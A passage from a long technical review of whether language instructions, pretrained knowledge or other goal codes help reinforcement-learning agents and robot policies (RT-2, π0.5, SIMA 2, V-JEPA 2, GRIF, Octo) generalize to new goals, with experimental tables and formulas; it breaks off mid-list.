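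There is little direct evidence for the hypothesis. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) objected that the 2021 paper repeated its thesis without offering specific evidence for it. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaZero, a program that discovered new strategies for chess and Go through reinforcement learning. But AlphaZero always had the same goal, to win the game, so its success doesn't show that an agent trained on reward can pursue a new one.

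The argument also shows only that abstractions would be useful, not that training will produce them, just as a word code makes recombination possible but doesn't guarantee it. The McGill lecture concedes that most environments in RL research are not rich enough for the hypothesis to apply. This makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on the simulator. A better test is to make the environment richer in stages and measure whether generalization improves.

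### The same words in richer worlds

Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) ran tests of this kind in *Environmental Drivers of Systematicity and Generalisation in a Situated Agent*. Their agent receives an image and a short instruction such as "lift a helicopter". A recurrent network processes the words, and the whole agent learns by reinforcement from random initial weights. In most of the experiments, they kept the type of instruction the same and changed the agent's experience, so the presence of language can't explain the differences in generalization.

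The first experiments showed that the agent could generalize. In a simulated 3D room, it learned to find every object in a set and to lift some of them, which meant raising an object above half a metre for two seconds. When asked to lift the objects it had only learned to find, it did so with near-perfect accuracy. In a harder version, the agent learned to lift every object and to put some of them on a bed or a tray. It then put the remaining objects in the right place more than 90% of the time.

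The agent had much more trouble with negation. In each trial the room contained two objects, and "find a not box" meant going to the one that wasn't a box. Hill and colleagues trained the agent to find every object, but taught it negated instructions for only 6, 40 or 100 of them. They then tested negation with eight other objects. After training on six, the agent was right only 40% of the time, worse than guessing. They suspect it had learned "not a box" as a name for the other training objects, a rule that doesn't extend to new words. After training on 100, it was right 78% of the time.

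| Task | Condition | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on held-out instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 6 words | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Negation | 40 words | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Negation | 100 words | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Putting objects on a bed | Grid world, fixed view | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Putting objects on a bed | Grid world, view centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Putting objects on a bed | 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |
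| Choosing by colour and shape | Classifier with one image | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Choosing by colour and shape | Agent that moves | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Hill and colleagues acknowledge that more training data unsurprisingly improves generalization. Their results on putting are more interesting because the number of objects was held constant. The agent learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and was then tested on putting the other seven there. It succeeded 40% of the time in a two-dimensional grid world seen from above and 63% of the time in the 3D room. The difference was statistically significant, although each condition had only five trained agents.

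Most of the difference came from the point of view. When Hill and colleagues centred the grid-world image on the agent and showed only the surrounding 5 × 5 squares, accuracy rose to 60%. In a control that kept the view centred but widened it to show the whole room, accuracy was 64%, so hiding part of the room didn't cause the improvement. A likely explanation is that when the view is centred on the agent, a bed two squares to its left appears in the same place in the image wherever the agent stands, so the agent can reuse what it learned in one corner of the room in another. With a fixed view, the same arrangement produces a different image in each position.

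The last comparison was between an agent that could move and a classifier that saw only the first image of each episode. They used the same network apart from its final layer, and both had to choose between two objects according to an instruction such as "find a red ball". The agent chose by walking up to an object and bumping into it. On new combinations of colour and shape, the classifier was right 80% of the time and the agent 100%.

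Hill and colleagues attribute the agent's advantage to the many views it had of each object, which they describe as an implicit form of data augmentation. On this explanation, the advantage came more from varied experience than from action itself. A passive learner could get the same views from a recording of the agent's walk, and the comparison doesn't rule out that it might have generalized equally well. The classifier may also have done worse partly because it had trouble perceiving the objects, since it saw them from further away and made some errors even on its training instructions.

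These experiments suggest that when an agent generalizes after training on compositional instructions, the instructions may not be the cause, because agents given the same kind of instruction reached 40% accuracy in one world and 63% in another. But every agent in the table received words, so Hill and colleagues had to remove them to find out whether they contributed anything.

### Taking the words away

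The experiment used a purpose-built grid-world task that an agent could learn with or without instructions. Each episode began with eight objects in random positions, four of one type and four of another. A type was a combination of colour and shape, and the two types in an episode differed in only one of these (for example, red squares and red circles). The program chose one type as correct. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each correct object it collected, and the episode ended when it had collected all four or touched a wrong one.

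One agent received the name of the correct type, such as "red square", and could therefore earn 4 in every episode. The other received no words, so it had to pick its first object at random. If that object earned a reward, which the agent received as an input on the next step, it could collect the other three of the same type. If not, the episode ended. The wordless agent could therefore average at most 2.

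Comparing these raw scores would have shown only that an agent without instructions has to guess. Hill and colleagues therefore counted only the episodes in which the first object was correct, because from then on both agents had enough information to finish the task. They trained the agents on half of the colour-shape combinations and tested them on the rest.

The wordless agent did somewhat worse on the training combinations and worse by a similar amount on the new ones, so performance fell about equally from training to test with and without language. As training continued, the difference between the two agents became negligible, and both did far better than chance on combinations they had never collected. Hill and colleagues call the analysis "not conclusive", but say that language may not have played a significant role in the generalization they observed in their other experiments.

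The result shows that an agent can extend its behaviour to new combinations of attributes without learning a word for either attribute. It is weaker evidence that the agent represents colour and shape separately, because all four red squares look the same. Once the agent has been rewarded for collecting one, it could find the other three by matching images. An agent given the words "red square" has to connect each word with a visual property, so the two agents may have reached similar scores by different means.

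The experiment also doesn't show that anyone can give a new goal to an agent without language. Designers who wanted this agent to collect red squares couldn't tell it so in advance. They would have to let it choose, then reward it or end the episode. A wrong first choice in a grid world only uses up an episode, but in a kitchen it might break a bowl. Hill and colleagues excluded the episodes with a wrong first choice, so their results leave out the part of the task where an instruction makes the most difference.

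A reward for collecting a red square is also ambiguous, because it fits "collect squares" and "collect everything red" as well as "collect red squares". The agent responded by collecting objects that matched in both colour and shape because every training episode had rewarded such matches. The designers would have to retrain it if they wanted it to collect everything red.

### Learning which actions lead to which states

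Designers can give a wordless agent a new goal without retraining it if the agent has learned to reach whatever state they specify. Hindsight relabelling made this practical for robot arms. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, developed a simpler method that needs no hand-written reward and no measure of distance to the goal. The agent learns to distinguish states that followed from its actions from states that didn't. Training proceeds as follows:

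1. The algorithm draws a state s and an action a from the agent's stored experience.
2. It draws a state g⁺ that the agent reached later in the same attempt. The delay is random, and short delays are more likely than long ones. With γ = 0.99, it averages about 100 steps.
3. It draws a second state g⁻ from the future of some other, randomly chosen state and action.
4. One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a), and another turns each candidate goal into a vector ψ(g). The score f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) is high when the two vectors point in similar directions.
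5. Training adjusts both networks to maximize the average of

log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts a score into a number between 0 and 1.

The first term grows when the true future gets a high score, and the second grows when the unrelated state gets a low one. Eysenbach and colleagues show that the score that maximizes this objective is

f\*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

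Here p(g | s, a) is the probability of being in state g later, after taking action a in state s, with distant moments counting for less. The denominator p(g) is the probability of g across all stored experience. Suppose the red mug ends up in the sink in 5% of all stored futures, 20% of those after the robot grips its handle, and 10% of those after it nudges the mug. Gripping then scores log 4 ≈ 1.39 and nudging scores log 2 ≈ 0.69. The policy learns to choose the action with the highest score for the current goal. Since p(g) is the same for both actions, it doesn't affect the choice.

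In effect, the score is the value function of a goal-conditioned agent, up to a factor that doesn't depend on the action. Eysenbach and colleagues say their paper can be read, roughly, as showing that hindsight relabelling is itself an RL algorithm and not just an addition to one. But because the score pools experience from attempts at many goals, it estimates how often the agent reaches g through its average behaviour, which may be much less often than when it is trying to reach g. To prove that the method converges, Eysenbach and colleagues had to add a step that discards some training examples.

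The vectors ψ(g) are a goal code that the agent has learned by acting. Two states get similar codes if the same situations and actions tend to lead to both, which differs from similarity in a word code. The objective rewards the networks for representing colour, because a red mug in view now will probably still be in view later, and this helps to identify the true future. But it doesn't require them to store colour in a form that they can recombine with any shape.

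### Long routes from short ones

Contrastive training improves greatly with larger networks. Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, used a variant in which the networks must pick the true future g_i from a whole batch of candidates g_j. Training minimizes the average of

−log [exp f(s_i, a_i, g_i) / Σ_j exp f(s_i, a_i, g_j)],

where f now depends on the distance between the two vectors. Most RL networks have two to five layers, and Wang and colleagues built networks with up to 1,024. Their agents explored simulated worlds from scratch, without demonstrations or instructions.

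Agents were scored by how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode they spent near the goal. Deeper networks, with up to 64 layers, scored 2 to 5 times as high as four-layer networks on tasks with a robot arm, more than 20 times as high in long mazes, and more than 50 times as high on tasks with a simulated humanoid. The largest gains probably reflect very low scores from the four-layer networks as well as good scores from the deeper ones. But the humanoid's behaviour also changed. With four layers it fell over or threw itself towards the goal, with 16 it walked there upright, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze.

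Wang and colleagues also examined what the networks had learned about a maze in which an ant-like robot first has to move away from its goal. The four-layer network gave high values to positions close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer network gave high values to positions along the route around the wall. No one had described the maze to the robot or told it that walls matter, so this is good evidence that interaction can teach an agent how the goals in its world relate to one another.

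The test closest to systematic generalization measured whether the agent could combine short routes into a longer one, which researchers call stitching. In a U-shaped maze, Wang and colleagues trained the ant only on starts and goals at most 3 units apart, then tested it on goals further away, up to the maze's full 6-unit span. With four layers, the ant reached only the nearest test goal, 4 units away. With 16 layers it had moderate success, and with 64 it sometimes reached the most distant goal. They describe this as some degree of stitching.

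Depth helped partly because the deeper agents explored better. To separate exploration from learning ability, Wang and colleagues had one agent collect the data that both a deep and a shallow network learned from. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collecting agent had a deep network, but both did badly when it had a shallow network and so explored less of the world. A more capable network couldn't make up for data that covered too little, which supports the claim in the reward-is-enough argument that agents need rich experience.

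Wang and colleagues also ran preliminary experiments on OGBench, a 2024 benchmark for goal-conditioned agents that learn from a fixed collection of recordings. They found little evidence that deeper contrastive networks did better there, and the four-layer networks often had the highest success rate. The lack of exploration can't fully explain this, because the deep learner in the previous experiment didn't collect its own data either. But that learner's data kept growing as the collecting agent improved, which may have mattered.

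Stitching is a form of goal generalization, and the agents achieved it without words. But the ant recombined stretches of a route, and each of its goals was a place in a maze it had already explored. As in the robot-arm experiments by Andrychowicz and colleagues, the designers had decided which features of a state counted as the goal. The maze results therefore don't show that an agent that learned about red mugs and blue bowls from interaction alone would know what to do with a red bowl.

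### Goals that no single state expresses

Suppose a robot has to sort the objects on a table by colour. The designers can give a contrastive agent a photograph of a sorted table to try to reproduce. But the photograph doesn't show that colour is what matters, and if the next table holds different objects, nobody can photograph the result until somebody has sorted them. The agent can reach a state that satisfies the goal without learning why that state is a success.

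A defender of the interactive view can reply that such goals are easy to express as rewards. For instance, the reward could be the number of objects whose nearest neighbour has the same colour. This reward can be computed for any table, and an agent that maximizes it over thousands of tables has to respond to colour, whatever the objects are. The agent without language in Hill and colleagues' experiment learned something similar on a small scale. It collected every object of the rewarded type wherever the objects lay, a goal that no single target state describes.

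This reply shows that interaction can teach an agent an abstract goal, but not that the agent can switch to a different goal on request. A robot that has learned to sort by colour from reward would need a new reward and more practice before it could sort by shape. Silver and Sutton grant that an agent with a single reward doesn't, on the surface, seem like something people could steer towards whatever they want.

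Their solution is a reward that depends on the user. A neural network would observe the agent's interactions with the user and the world, and compute the reward from measurable signals. If the user asked the agent to "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. If the user asked for help learning Spanish, the reward might be the user's exam results. The user's satisfaction would then correct the reward over time, so a small amount of human data could guide a large amount of learning from experience.

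Both requests are in English, so words select the goal in this design, even though interaction supplies the skills and the abstractions behind them. The problem of generalizing to new goals also remains, because the reward network, like IMAGINE's, must evaluate success for requests it has never received. Silver and Sutton offer their proposal as a sketch and report no experiments with it. They don't explain how the network would link fitness to heart rate and sleep before receiving any feedback.

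## The case that the gain comes from pretrained knowledge

A model trained on a lot of text has already learned how fitness relates to heart rate and sleep, because people often write about it. Some researchers think that an instruction helps mainly by giving the agent access to such knowledge, which would mean that the gain comes from pretraining and not from the form of the goal. Luketina and colleagues argued along these lines in 2019, proposing that instruction-following agents should draw on general text as well as text about the task.

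If this view is right, an agent given instructions but no pretrained weights should generalize badly. Pretraining should also help more with new words and objects than with new movements, because the web has names and photographs for almost everything in a kitchen but few records of the joint angles and grip forces a robot needs to handle those things.

### New words for familiar objects

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá et al., 2020) tested an agent on new words in a simulated 3D room. In one task, the agent had to find and lift the object named in an instruction such as "Find a pillow". In the other, it had to put one of three movable objects on a bed or a tray.

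A program generated all the training instructions from templates, and those for the putting task contained only 19 distinct words. For the tests, some people supplied synonyms, such as "cup" for "mug", and others looked at the room and typed instructions in their own words. These typed instructions for the putting task contained 180 distinct words, along with typing errors and wrong names for objects.

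Some agents learned an encoder for the instructions from random weights together with the policy, while others used BERT, a language model pretrained on text, and kept its weights fixed. BERT gives each word a vector that depends on the words around it, and words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors. The table shows success rates on the putting task, where random placement would succeed 17% of the time.

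| Instruction encoder | Training instructions | Synonym for the object | Synonyms for object and destination | Free-form human instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 98% | 30% | 10% | 42% |
| From scratch, with typing errors in training | 97% | 36% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 94% | 57% | 49% |
| BERT with an extra trained layer, and typing errors in training | 98% | 88% | 70% | 70% |

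All of these agents received sentences and practised on the same objects, so the form of the goal can't explain why BERT did so much better on synonyms. Pretraining was less decisive for the free-form instructions, where plain BERT did worse than an encoder that learned from scratch but had practised with simulated typing errors. The best agent combined pretraining with this practice and reached 70%, about the same as the 69% scored by people new to the task in a short trial.

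Every test instruction referred to an object the agent had already handled and an action it had already practised. The agent only had to treat an unfamiliar phrase as equivalent to a familiar one, as in Chan and colleagues' synonym test. Because of pretraining, the designers did not have to list every phrase people might use.

*SIMA 2* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that plays video games with a keyboard and mouse. Its developers built it from Gemini, a large pretrained model, and trained it to play using only English instructions. But it can also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and it chops down a tree when given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji. The developers present these as examples and give no success rates.

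### How a vision-language-action model is built

A text encoder can place "cushion" near "pillow", but it has never connected either word with an image. VLAs get this connection from a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and produces text. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023), in *RT-2*, gave VLAs their name and set out a simple recipe for building one:

1. They started with VLMs that had learned to caption images and answer questions about them, mostly from about a billion pairs of images and text from the web.
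2. They turned robot actions into text. An action moves the gripper along three axes, rotates it about three axes, and opens or closes it. A program divides the range of each of these seven quantities into 256 equal bins and writes down the bin number. An eighth number signals whether the task is over. A complete action is then a string such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255".
3. They rewrote each moment of a demonstration as a question and an answer. The question contains the camera image and asks what action the robot should take to carry out the instruction. The answer is the string for the recorded action.
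4. They trained the model on these questions together with the original web data, a procedure they call co-fine-tuning. Robot examples made up between half and two-thirds of the mixture. For both kinds of data, training minimizes −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | image, text, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁), where yᵢ is the i-th token, or unit of text, in the correct answer. The model thus learns the numbers in an action in the same way as the words in a caption.
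5. When the robot runs, a program restricts the output to valid action numbers and converts them back into movements. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on remote computers and chose one to three actions per second.

Producing an action one number at a time is slow, so some later VLAs add a separate action module. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a household robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence. It pairs a pretrained VLM of about 2 billion parameters with an "action expert" of 300 million, which turns random noise into movement by a method called flow matching. During training, the algorithm takes a recorded sequence of 50 actions, a, and mixes it with noise, ω:

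a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ω,

where τ is between 0 and 1. The action expert receives this mixture along with the VLM's representation of the images and the instruction. It learns to predict ω − a, the difference between the noise and the real actions. To act, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a tenth of its prediction at each of ten steps, which leaves a usable sequence of movements.

Before it moves, π0.5 also writes itself a shorter instruction. If o is what the robot observes, ℓ the user's command and ℓ′ the subtask the model writes, then

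π(a, ℓ′ | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, ℓ′) π(ℓ′ | o, ℓ).

When told to clean a kitchen, the model might generate the subtask "pick up the plate" and then choose its movements based on that phrase and the camera images. Pretrained knowledge can help it choose a sensible subtask and find the plate.

Training on robot data can overwrite some of this knowledge, so Brohan and colleagues kept web data in the training mixture. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) addressed the problem differently when adapting π0.5 to a small robot dataset, using errors in the predicted actions to update the action module but not the pretrained VLM.

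### An object the robot has never handled

One instruction in the RT-2 tests was "pick octopus toy", although the robot data contained no octopus toy. On the pretraining view, the model can still follow the instruction because it learned from web data to connect the word "octopus" with what an octopus looks like. In the robot data, the correct response to "pick apple" or "pick sponge" was always to move the gripper towards the object that matched the noun. If the model has learned this rule, it will move the gripper towards the toy. The web data contains no grasps, so the model then has to close the gripper as it would on a familiar object of similar shape.

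There is some direct evidence that pretrained models can find the object named in an instruction. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) presents maps of where its VLM locates that object, and they are precise for new objects even in cluttered scenes. Some of RT-2's failures suggest that handling the object is a separate problem. In one set of tests where the robot had to push objects that were new to it, it moved to the right object, but a pen rolled off the table, and it pushed a banana too far from its centre of mass to control it.

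Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with four earlier methods trained on the same robot demonstrations. They had collected these demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. RT-1 is a small network without vision-language model (VLM) pretraining. VC-1 and R3M use pretrained image representations, and MOO uses a separate VLM to mark the target object in the image. The last column averages results for new objects, backgrounds and environments.

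| Model | Tasks from training | New objects, easy | New objects, hard | Average on all new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 45% | 32% | 14% | 12% |
| VC-1 | 63% | 34% | 10% | 10% |
| RT-1 | 92% | 31% | 43% | 32% |
| MOO | 75% | 58% | 48% | 35% |
| RT-2, 55 billion parameters | 91% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| RT-2, 12 billion parameters | 93% | 84% | 76% | 62% |

RT-1 and RT-2 did equally well on tasks from training, so RT-2's advantage was in generalization. But RT-1 has only 35 million parameters, and it isn't a control without any pretraining, because its language encoder was pretrained. To separate the effect of pretraining from that of size, Brohan and colleagues trained versions of one RT-2 model in different ways and tested them under the same kinds of new conditions.

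| Size | From random weights | Pretrained, then trained on robot data only | Pretrained, then trained on robot and web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | 9% | 42% | 44% |
| 55 billion parameters | Not tested | 52% | 63% |

Pretrained weights raised the smaller model's score from 9% to 42%, but this probably overstates what pretraining adds. A network with 5 billion parameters is hard to train from random weights on robot data alone, and the much smaller RT-1 scored 32%. The smaller RT-2 scored only 10 to 12 points higher than RT-1, while the larger one scored about 30 points higher. The benefit of pretraining therefore seems to depend heavily on model size.

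RT-2 also followed instructions that referred to things absent from the robot data. One was "push coke can on top of heart", where the heart was a picture on the table. On a set of these instructions, which also involved arithmetic, logos and photographs of people, the two versions of RT-2 succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. The version that scored 40% overall did better at arithmetic, which Brohan and colleagues attribute to its different pretraining data. This is weak evidence for the pretraining view, because the arithmetic scores of 35% and 25% represent only 7 and 5 successes in 20 trials.

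Black and colleagues ran a more focused test with five kinds of object absent from π0.5's robot data: a funnel, a pill bottle, a lighter, a grill lighter and safety goggles. The robot had to put one of the five in a drawer. The experimenters placed the target further away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would pick the right object only about 20% of the time. Removing web data from the training mixture made the robot significantly worse at choosing the object named in the instruction.

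This version of π0.5 still started from a web-pretrained VLM, so the result understates the total contribution of web knowledge. But other data also helped with new objects. Performance on them fell when Black and colleagues removed data from other robots, and rose as they increased the number of homes in the training data from 3 to 104. Each new home contained new household items, so the robot had more practice at matching names to objects.

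The RT-2 and π0.5 results both indicate that pretraining helps robots find new objects by name, but the companies that built these models ran all of the tests themselves.

### New homes and new games

Black and colleagues tested household robots in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from training. The robots had four tasks: putting dishes in the sink, putting items in a drawer, putting laundry in a basket and making a bed. Each version of the model had ten trials per task. Removing web data made no statistically significant difference to overall performance, but removing demonstrations from other robots, whether recorded in other homes or in laboratories, made it significantly worse.

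The number of homes mattered too. The version trained in 104 homes did about as well as a version whose training included the test homes. So once the model has a pretrained VLM, varied robot experience seems to help it act in a new room more than additional web data does. Supporters of the interactive view would expect this, but π0.5 learned from demonstrations in which people operated the robots, not from its own trial and error.

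Web data mattered more when π0.5 had to choose its own subtasks. When Black and colleagues removed web data from the part of the system that chose them, the robot did significantly worse, especially at putting items in a drawer, which requires recognizing many kinds of object. But general knowledge alone was not enough. GPT-4, a far larger language model from 2023, did worst of all the alternatives at choosing subtasks, even with a description of the task and a list of common subtasks. A human expert who chose the subtasks also did slightly worse than π0.5. Good subtasks evidently depend on what the robot can do, which π0.5 had learned from robot data.

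The π0.5 tests don't show how a model without any pretrained weights would perform in a new scene. *VLM4VLA* (2026) compared pretrained and randomly initialized versions of the same VLAs on two simulated benchmarks. One of them, Calvin ABC-D, uses three environments for training and a fourth for testing. The randomly initialized models did substantially worse on both benchmarks at every size. *VLM4VLA* concludes that VLM pretraining is a prerequisite for strong generalization, but as with RT-2, a large network trained from scratch on robot data is a weak baseline.

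Other recent results suggest smaller gains from adding to a pretrained model. *UniWAM* (2026) combined about 5,000 hours of robot data with a similar amount of first-person human video. Adding questions and answers about images improved performance further. Average success on a simulated benchmark rose from 42.6% to 46.5% when training could change the pretrained VLM instead of keeping it fixed, so training on robot data still improved even a well-pretrained model.

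A new video game is a larger change of scene, because it has its own menus, rules and visual style. *SIMA 2* tested its agent on two games kept out of its training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. The agent outscored its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in both. In Minecraft, it succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 task categories, compared with two for SIMA 1. The tests were hard for people who had never played the games, who succeeded on their first attempts at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of the ASKA tasks.

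SIMA 2 improved on both Minecraft and ASKA, so its gain doesn't seem to come only from remembering facts about a famous game. Gemini may have learned a lot about Minecraft because the web is full of writing and pictures about it. ASKA became available only in June 2024 and probably appears much less in the pretraining data. But the agent could also have carried over what it had practised in the training games, which share many activities with ASKA, such as gathering wood and building.

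The comparison with SIMA 1 doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. SIMA 1 already used pretrained image encoders, although it learned language from scratch. SIMA 2 added Gemini, but it also added new training data, including written reasoning, and a stage of reinforcement learning in the training games. The developer again used its own tests.

SIMA 2's developers also used pretrained knowledge to judge success. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored recordings of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The developers adjusted the scoring instructions to bring the scores into line with human judgements on a small set of recordings. A pretrained model can therefore evaluate goals for which nobody has written a reward function, a problem that Silver and Sutton's fitness example left open. Like IMAGINE's learned reward function, though,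 the model may misjudge unfamiliar goals.

### New movements

Pretraining has helped least with motor skills. As Brohan and colleagues expected, web data did not give RT-2 new movements. The robot could apply a familiar movement to an unfamiliar object, but it did badly at wiping with a towel, folding a towel and grasping objects by a particular part such as a handle. The researchers suggest that robots might learn new skills from videos of people.

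Gemini had similar trouble with games before its developers trained it to play. On SIMA 2's training games, the smaller Gemini model succeeded at 3.2% of tasks and the larger one at 7.0%, even though the developers had worked hard on prompts to make the models produce actions in the right format. They conclude that pretraining on language and images doesn't by itself produce competent action.

*VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) complicates this conclusion. It gives a pretrained VLM with 27 billion parameters a written explanation of the commands that move a robot, but no demonstrations of the tasks. It reports that the model can manipulate objects and copes well with changes in their position, orientation and colour. The paper compares the model with VLAs that had 10 to 50 demonstrations of each task. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have happened because the models didn't know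 what their commands did. But reaching for a cup in a new position uses the same basic movements as reaching for it in the old one, so the result isn't evidence that a pretrained model can work out how to fold a towel.

Pretraining on movement is the kind that most plausibly helps a robot move. *APT* (2026) trains a VLA's action module to connect images with actions before it learns to follow instructions. A gate then controls how much the instruction changes the movements the module has already learned. This early training improved generalization in almost all the settings tested, and with more than one way of connecting the module to a VLM. For new kinds of object in new environments, the paper attributes the gain to large and varied robot data. Some of the generalization that people credit to a VLA's web knowledge may therefore come from what it learned about movement without language.

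### Pretraining without words

If the gain comes from pretrained knowledge, a model that learned from images alone should also help a robot generalize. The clearest example is V-JEPA 2, which learned from more than a million hours of internet video, according to the survey *World Models* (2026). During training, the model predicts hidden parts of a video as compact representations rather than pixels, so it can ignore details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves.

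*V-JEPA 2* (2025) adapted this model to robots with 62 hours of unlabeled robot recordings. The model learned from these to predict how an action would change the camera's view. The user gives the robot a goal by supplying an image of the desired result, or several images of intermediate steps. The robot then uses the model to predict the results of possible actions and chooses those that should bring it closest to the goal.

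In the developers' tests, robot arms using this method grasped and moved objects in new environments without task-specific training or a reward. The results show that a robot can gain useful knowledge about how objects move from video and apply it in a new scene when its goal is given without words. This counts against the idea that a robot needs language to benefit from pretraining.

But the image shows the robot which object to move and where to put it, which a VLA has to work out for itself. The robot doesn't have to know what a funnel is or which snack is healthy. A user who wants "a healthy snack" would have to choose the snack before making the image. Goals like this require knowing what words mean and how people classify things, and an instruction is the obvious way to use that knowledge.

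An agent can also combine goals given in words with goals given as images. *CoT-WAM* (2026) uses written descriptions of subtasks and images of their goals to train a pretrained VLM to represent a plan in a form that a separate action model can use. On LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the conditions of familiar tasks, removing the written descriptions from training lowered success by 1.9 percentage points, while removing the goal images lowered it by 4.75. Both effects are small, but they suggest that even when a robot takes its instructions in words, images can be more useful than written descriptions for training it to turn those instructions into movement.

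## Whether words do better than images, demonstrations and formal codes

V-JEPA 2's robot moved objects in new environments with only photographs as goals. In the example of the coloured shapes, nine numbered attributes would have worked as well as nine words. Any code that represents the parts of a goal separately may therefore have the same advantages over one-hot codes as sentences do. Few experiments have compared words with other codes on matched data, and the results don't all favour words.

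### What each code fixes and what it costs

A goal code costs effort twice, once when somebody labels the training data and again when a user states a new goal.

| Goal code | What it fixes | What it can't express, or leaves unclear | Labelling the training data | Stating a new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal image | The whole visible scene | Which details matter | Free, since the last frame of any recording will do | Someone must make a picture of the result |
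| Video of a person | The result and one way of reaching it | Which parts of the performance matter | A person performs each task | A person performs the new task |
| Mask over the target | Where the target is in the current view | What to do with the target | Something must locate the target in every frame | A word is enough if a detector knows it |
| Formal code | The listed conditions | Anything without a defined term | A program checks each term | A line of code |
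| Sentence | Whatever the words describe | Details the speaker took for granted | A person or program describes each recording | A few seconds of speech |

Sentences are easier than images to use when giving an agent a goal, but harder to collect as training labels. In the robot data used in *Goal Representations for Instruction Following* (Myers, He and colleagues, 2023), only 7,000 of 54,000 recordings had an instruction.

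### Goal images

Myers and colleagues tried to get the advantages of both codes. Their method, GRIF, trains one policy that receives a task code z from either of two encoders. One encoder turns an instruction ℓ into z = f(ℓ). The other turns a pair of images, the scene at the start and the scene at the end, into z = h(s₀, g). Training has two stages:

1. On the 7,000 labelled recordings, the algorithm makes the two codes for the same recording similar and the codes for different recordings dissimilar. This is the kind of contrastive training that taught the ant-like robot its maze, except that it matches instructions with image pairs instead of actions with later states.
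2. The policy then learns to imitate the actions in all 54,000 recordings. For those without an instruction, z comes from the images.

At test time the user gives only a sentence. If the sentence's code is close to the code for the right pair of images, the policy can use what it learned from the unlabelled recordings.

The second encoder needs the starting image because instructions often describe a change. A single final photograph can't show whether "Move the metal pan to the left" was carried out, since a pan in the middle of the table may have come from either side.

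GRIF succeeded on 81% of attempts, averaged over 15 instructions that were not in the labelled data. A policy that learned only from the labelled recordings and their sentences failed every attempt. This comparison alone does not show that the wordless data made the difference. The researchers also removed parts of GRIF one at a time, and averaging their results over the eight tasks in one scene gives the following success rates.

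| Version of GRIF | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 74% |
| Without the unlabelled recordings | 48% |
| Without the starting image | 41% |
| Without the training that aligns the two codes | 41% |
| Without CLIP | 8% |

CLIP is a model pretrained to match images with captions, and both of GRIF's encoders start from its weights. Without the unlabelled recordings, GRIF still reached 48% from the same 7,000 sentences that had left the simpler policy at zero. Removing CLIP hurt performance far more, so the experiment favours the pretraining view at least as much as goal images. Myers and colleagues also observed that dropping the unlabelled recordings mainly made the robot clumsier and seldom made it misunderstand the instruction, which suggests that the recordings helped it move more than they helped it understand language.

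The model learned to link words and images from fairly few labels. In one test, it was given a new instruction and had to pick the matching pair of before-and-after images from a batch of 256 examples. The right pair was among its top five choices 86% of the time after training on 7,000 instructions, 73% after 3,000 and 52% after 1,000.

*Octo* (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024) compares photographs with sentences as commands to a trained policy, which GRIF's tests don't do. Octo is an open-source robot policy that learned from 800,000 recordings and accepts an instruction or a goal image. During training, the algorithm randomly hid one or the other so that the policy would learn to work with either. On tasks with a small robot arm called the WidowX, the success rate was 25% higher with goal images than with instructions.

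Octo had less training with instructions than with goal images, however, because some of its 25 datasets had no instructions. A photograph of the finished task also shows details such as where on the table the spoon should end up, which a policy given the instruction "put the spoon on the towel" has to work out. Octo's result is evidence that images can direct a robot more precisely than sentences, but it doesn't show which of the two carries over better to a goal that nobody has photographed.

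### Videos of people

*BC-Z* (2022) reports the largest advantage for words in a comparison on real robots. It tested one system on 29 tasks absent from its training, most of which combined objects from two groups that had never appeared together in a training task. With four or five other objects on the table, the robot succeeded 32% of the time when given a sentence and 4% when given a video of a person doing the task. It succeeded at least once on 24 of the tasks with sentences and on nine with videos.

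This gap probably comes more from the encoders than from the codes. As Myers and colleagues describe the system, a pretrained text encoder turned the sentences into vectors. The video encoder had to learn from the project's own data, partly by being trained to produce vectors similar to those of the matching sentences. At best, then, it could reconstruct from pixels a code that the sentence provided directly. It did worst on tasks that mixed the two families of objects, which suggests that it had not learned to separate an object from the tasks it usually appeared in.

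A video of somebody putting a sponge in a bowl contains enough information to identify the task, and a person would usually understand it. The sentence gave the robot that information in a form that needed much less interpretation. A video encoder pretrained as thoroughly as the text encoder might reduce this practical advantage.

### Pointing at the object

A much simpler code marks the target in the agent's own view. Jiang and Lu (2024), in *Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in Minecraft, with instructions such as "hunt a cow". Their method converts the instruction into a map:

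1. GPT-4 extracts the name of the target, "cow".
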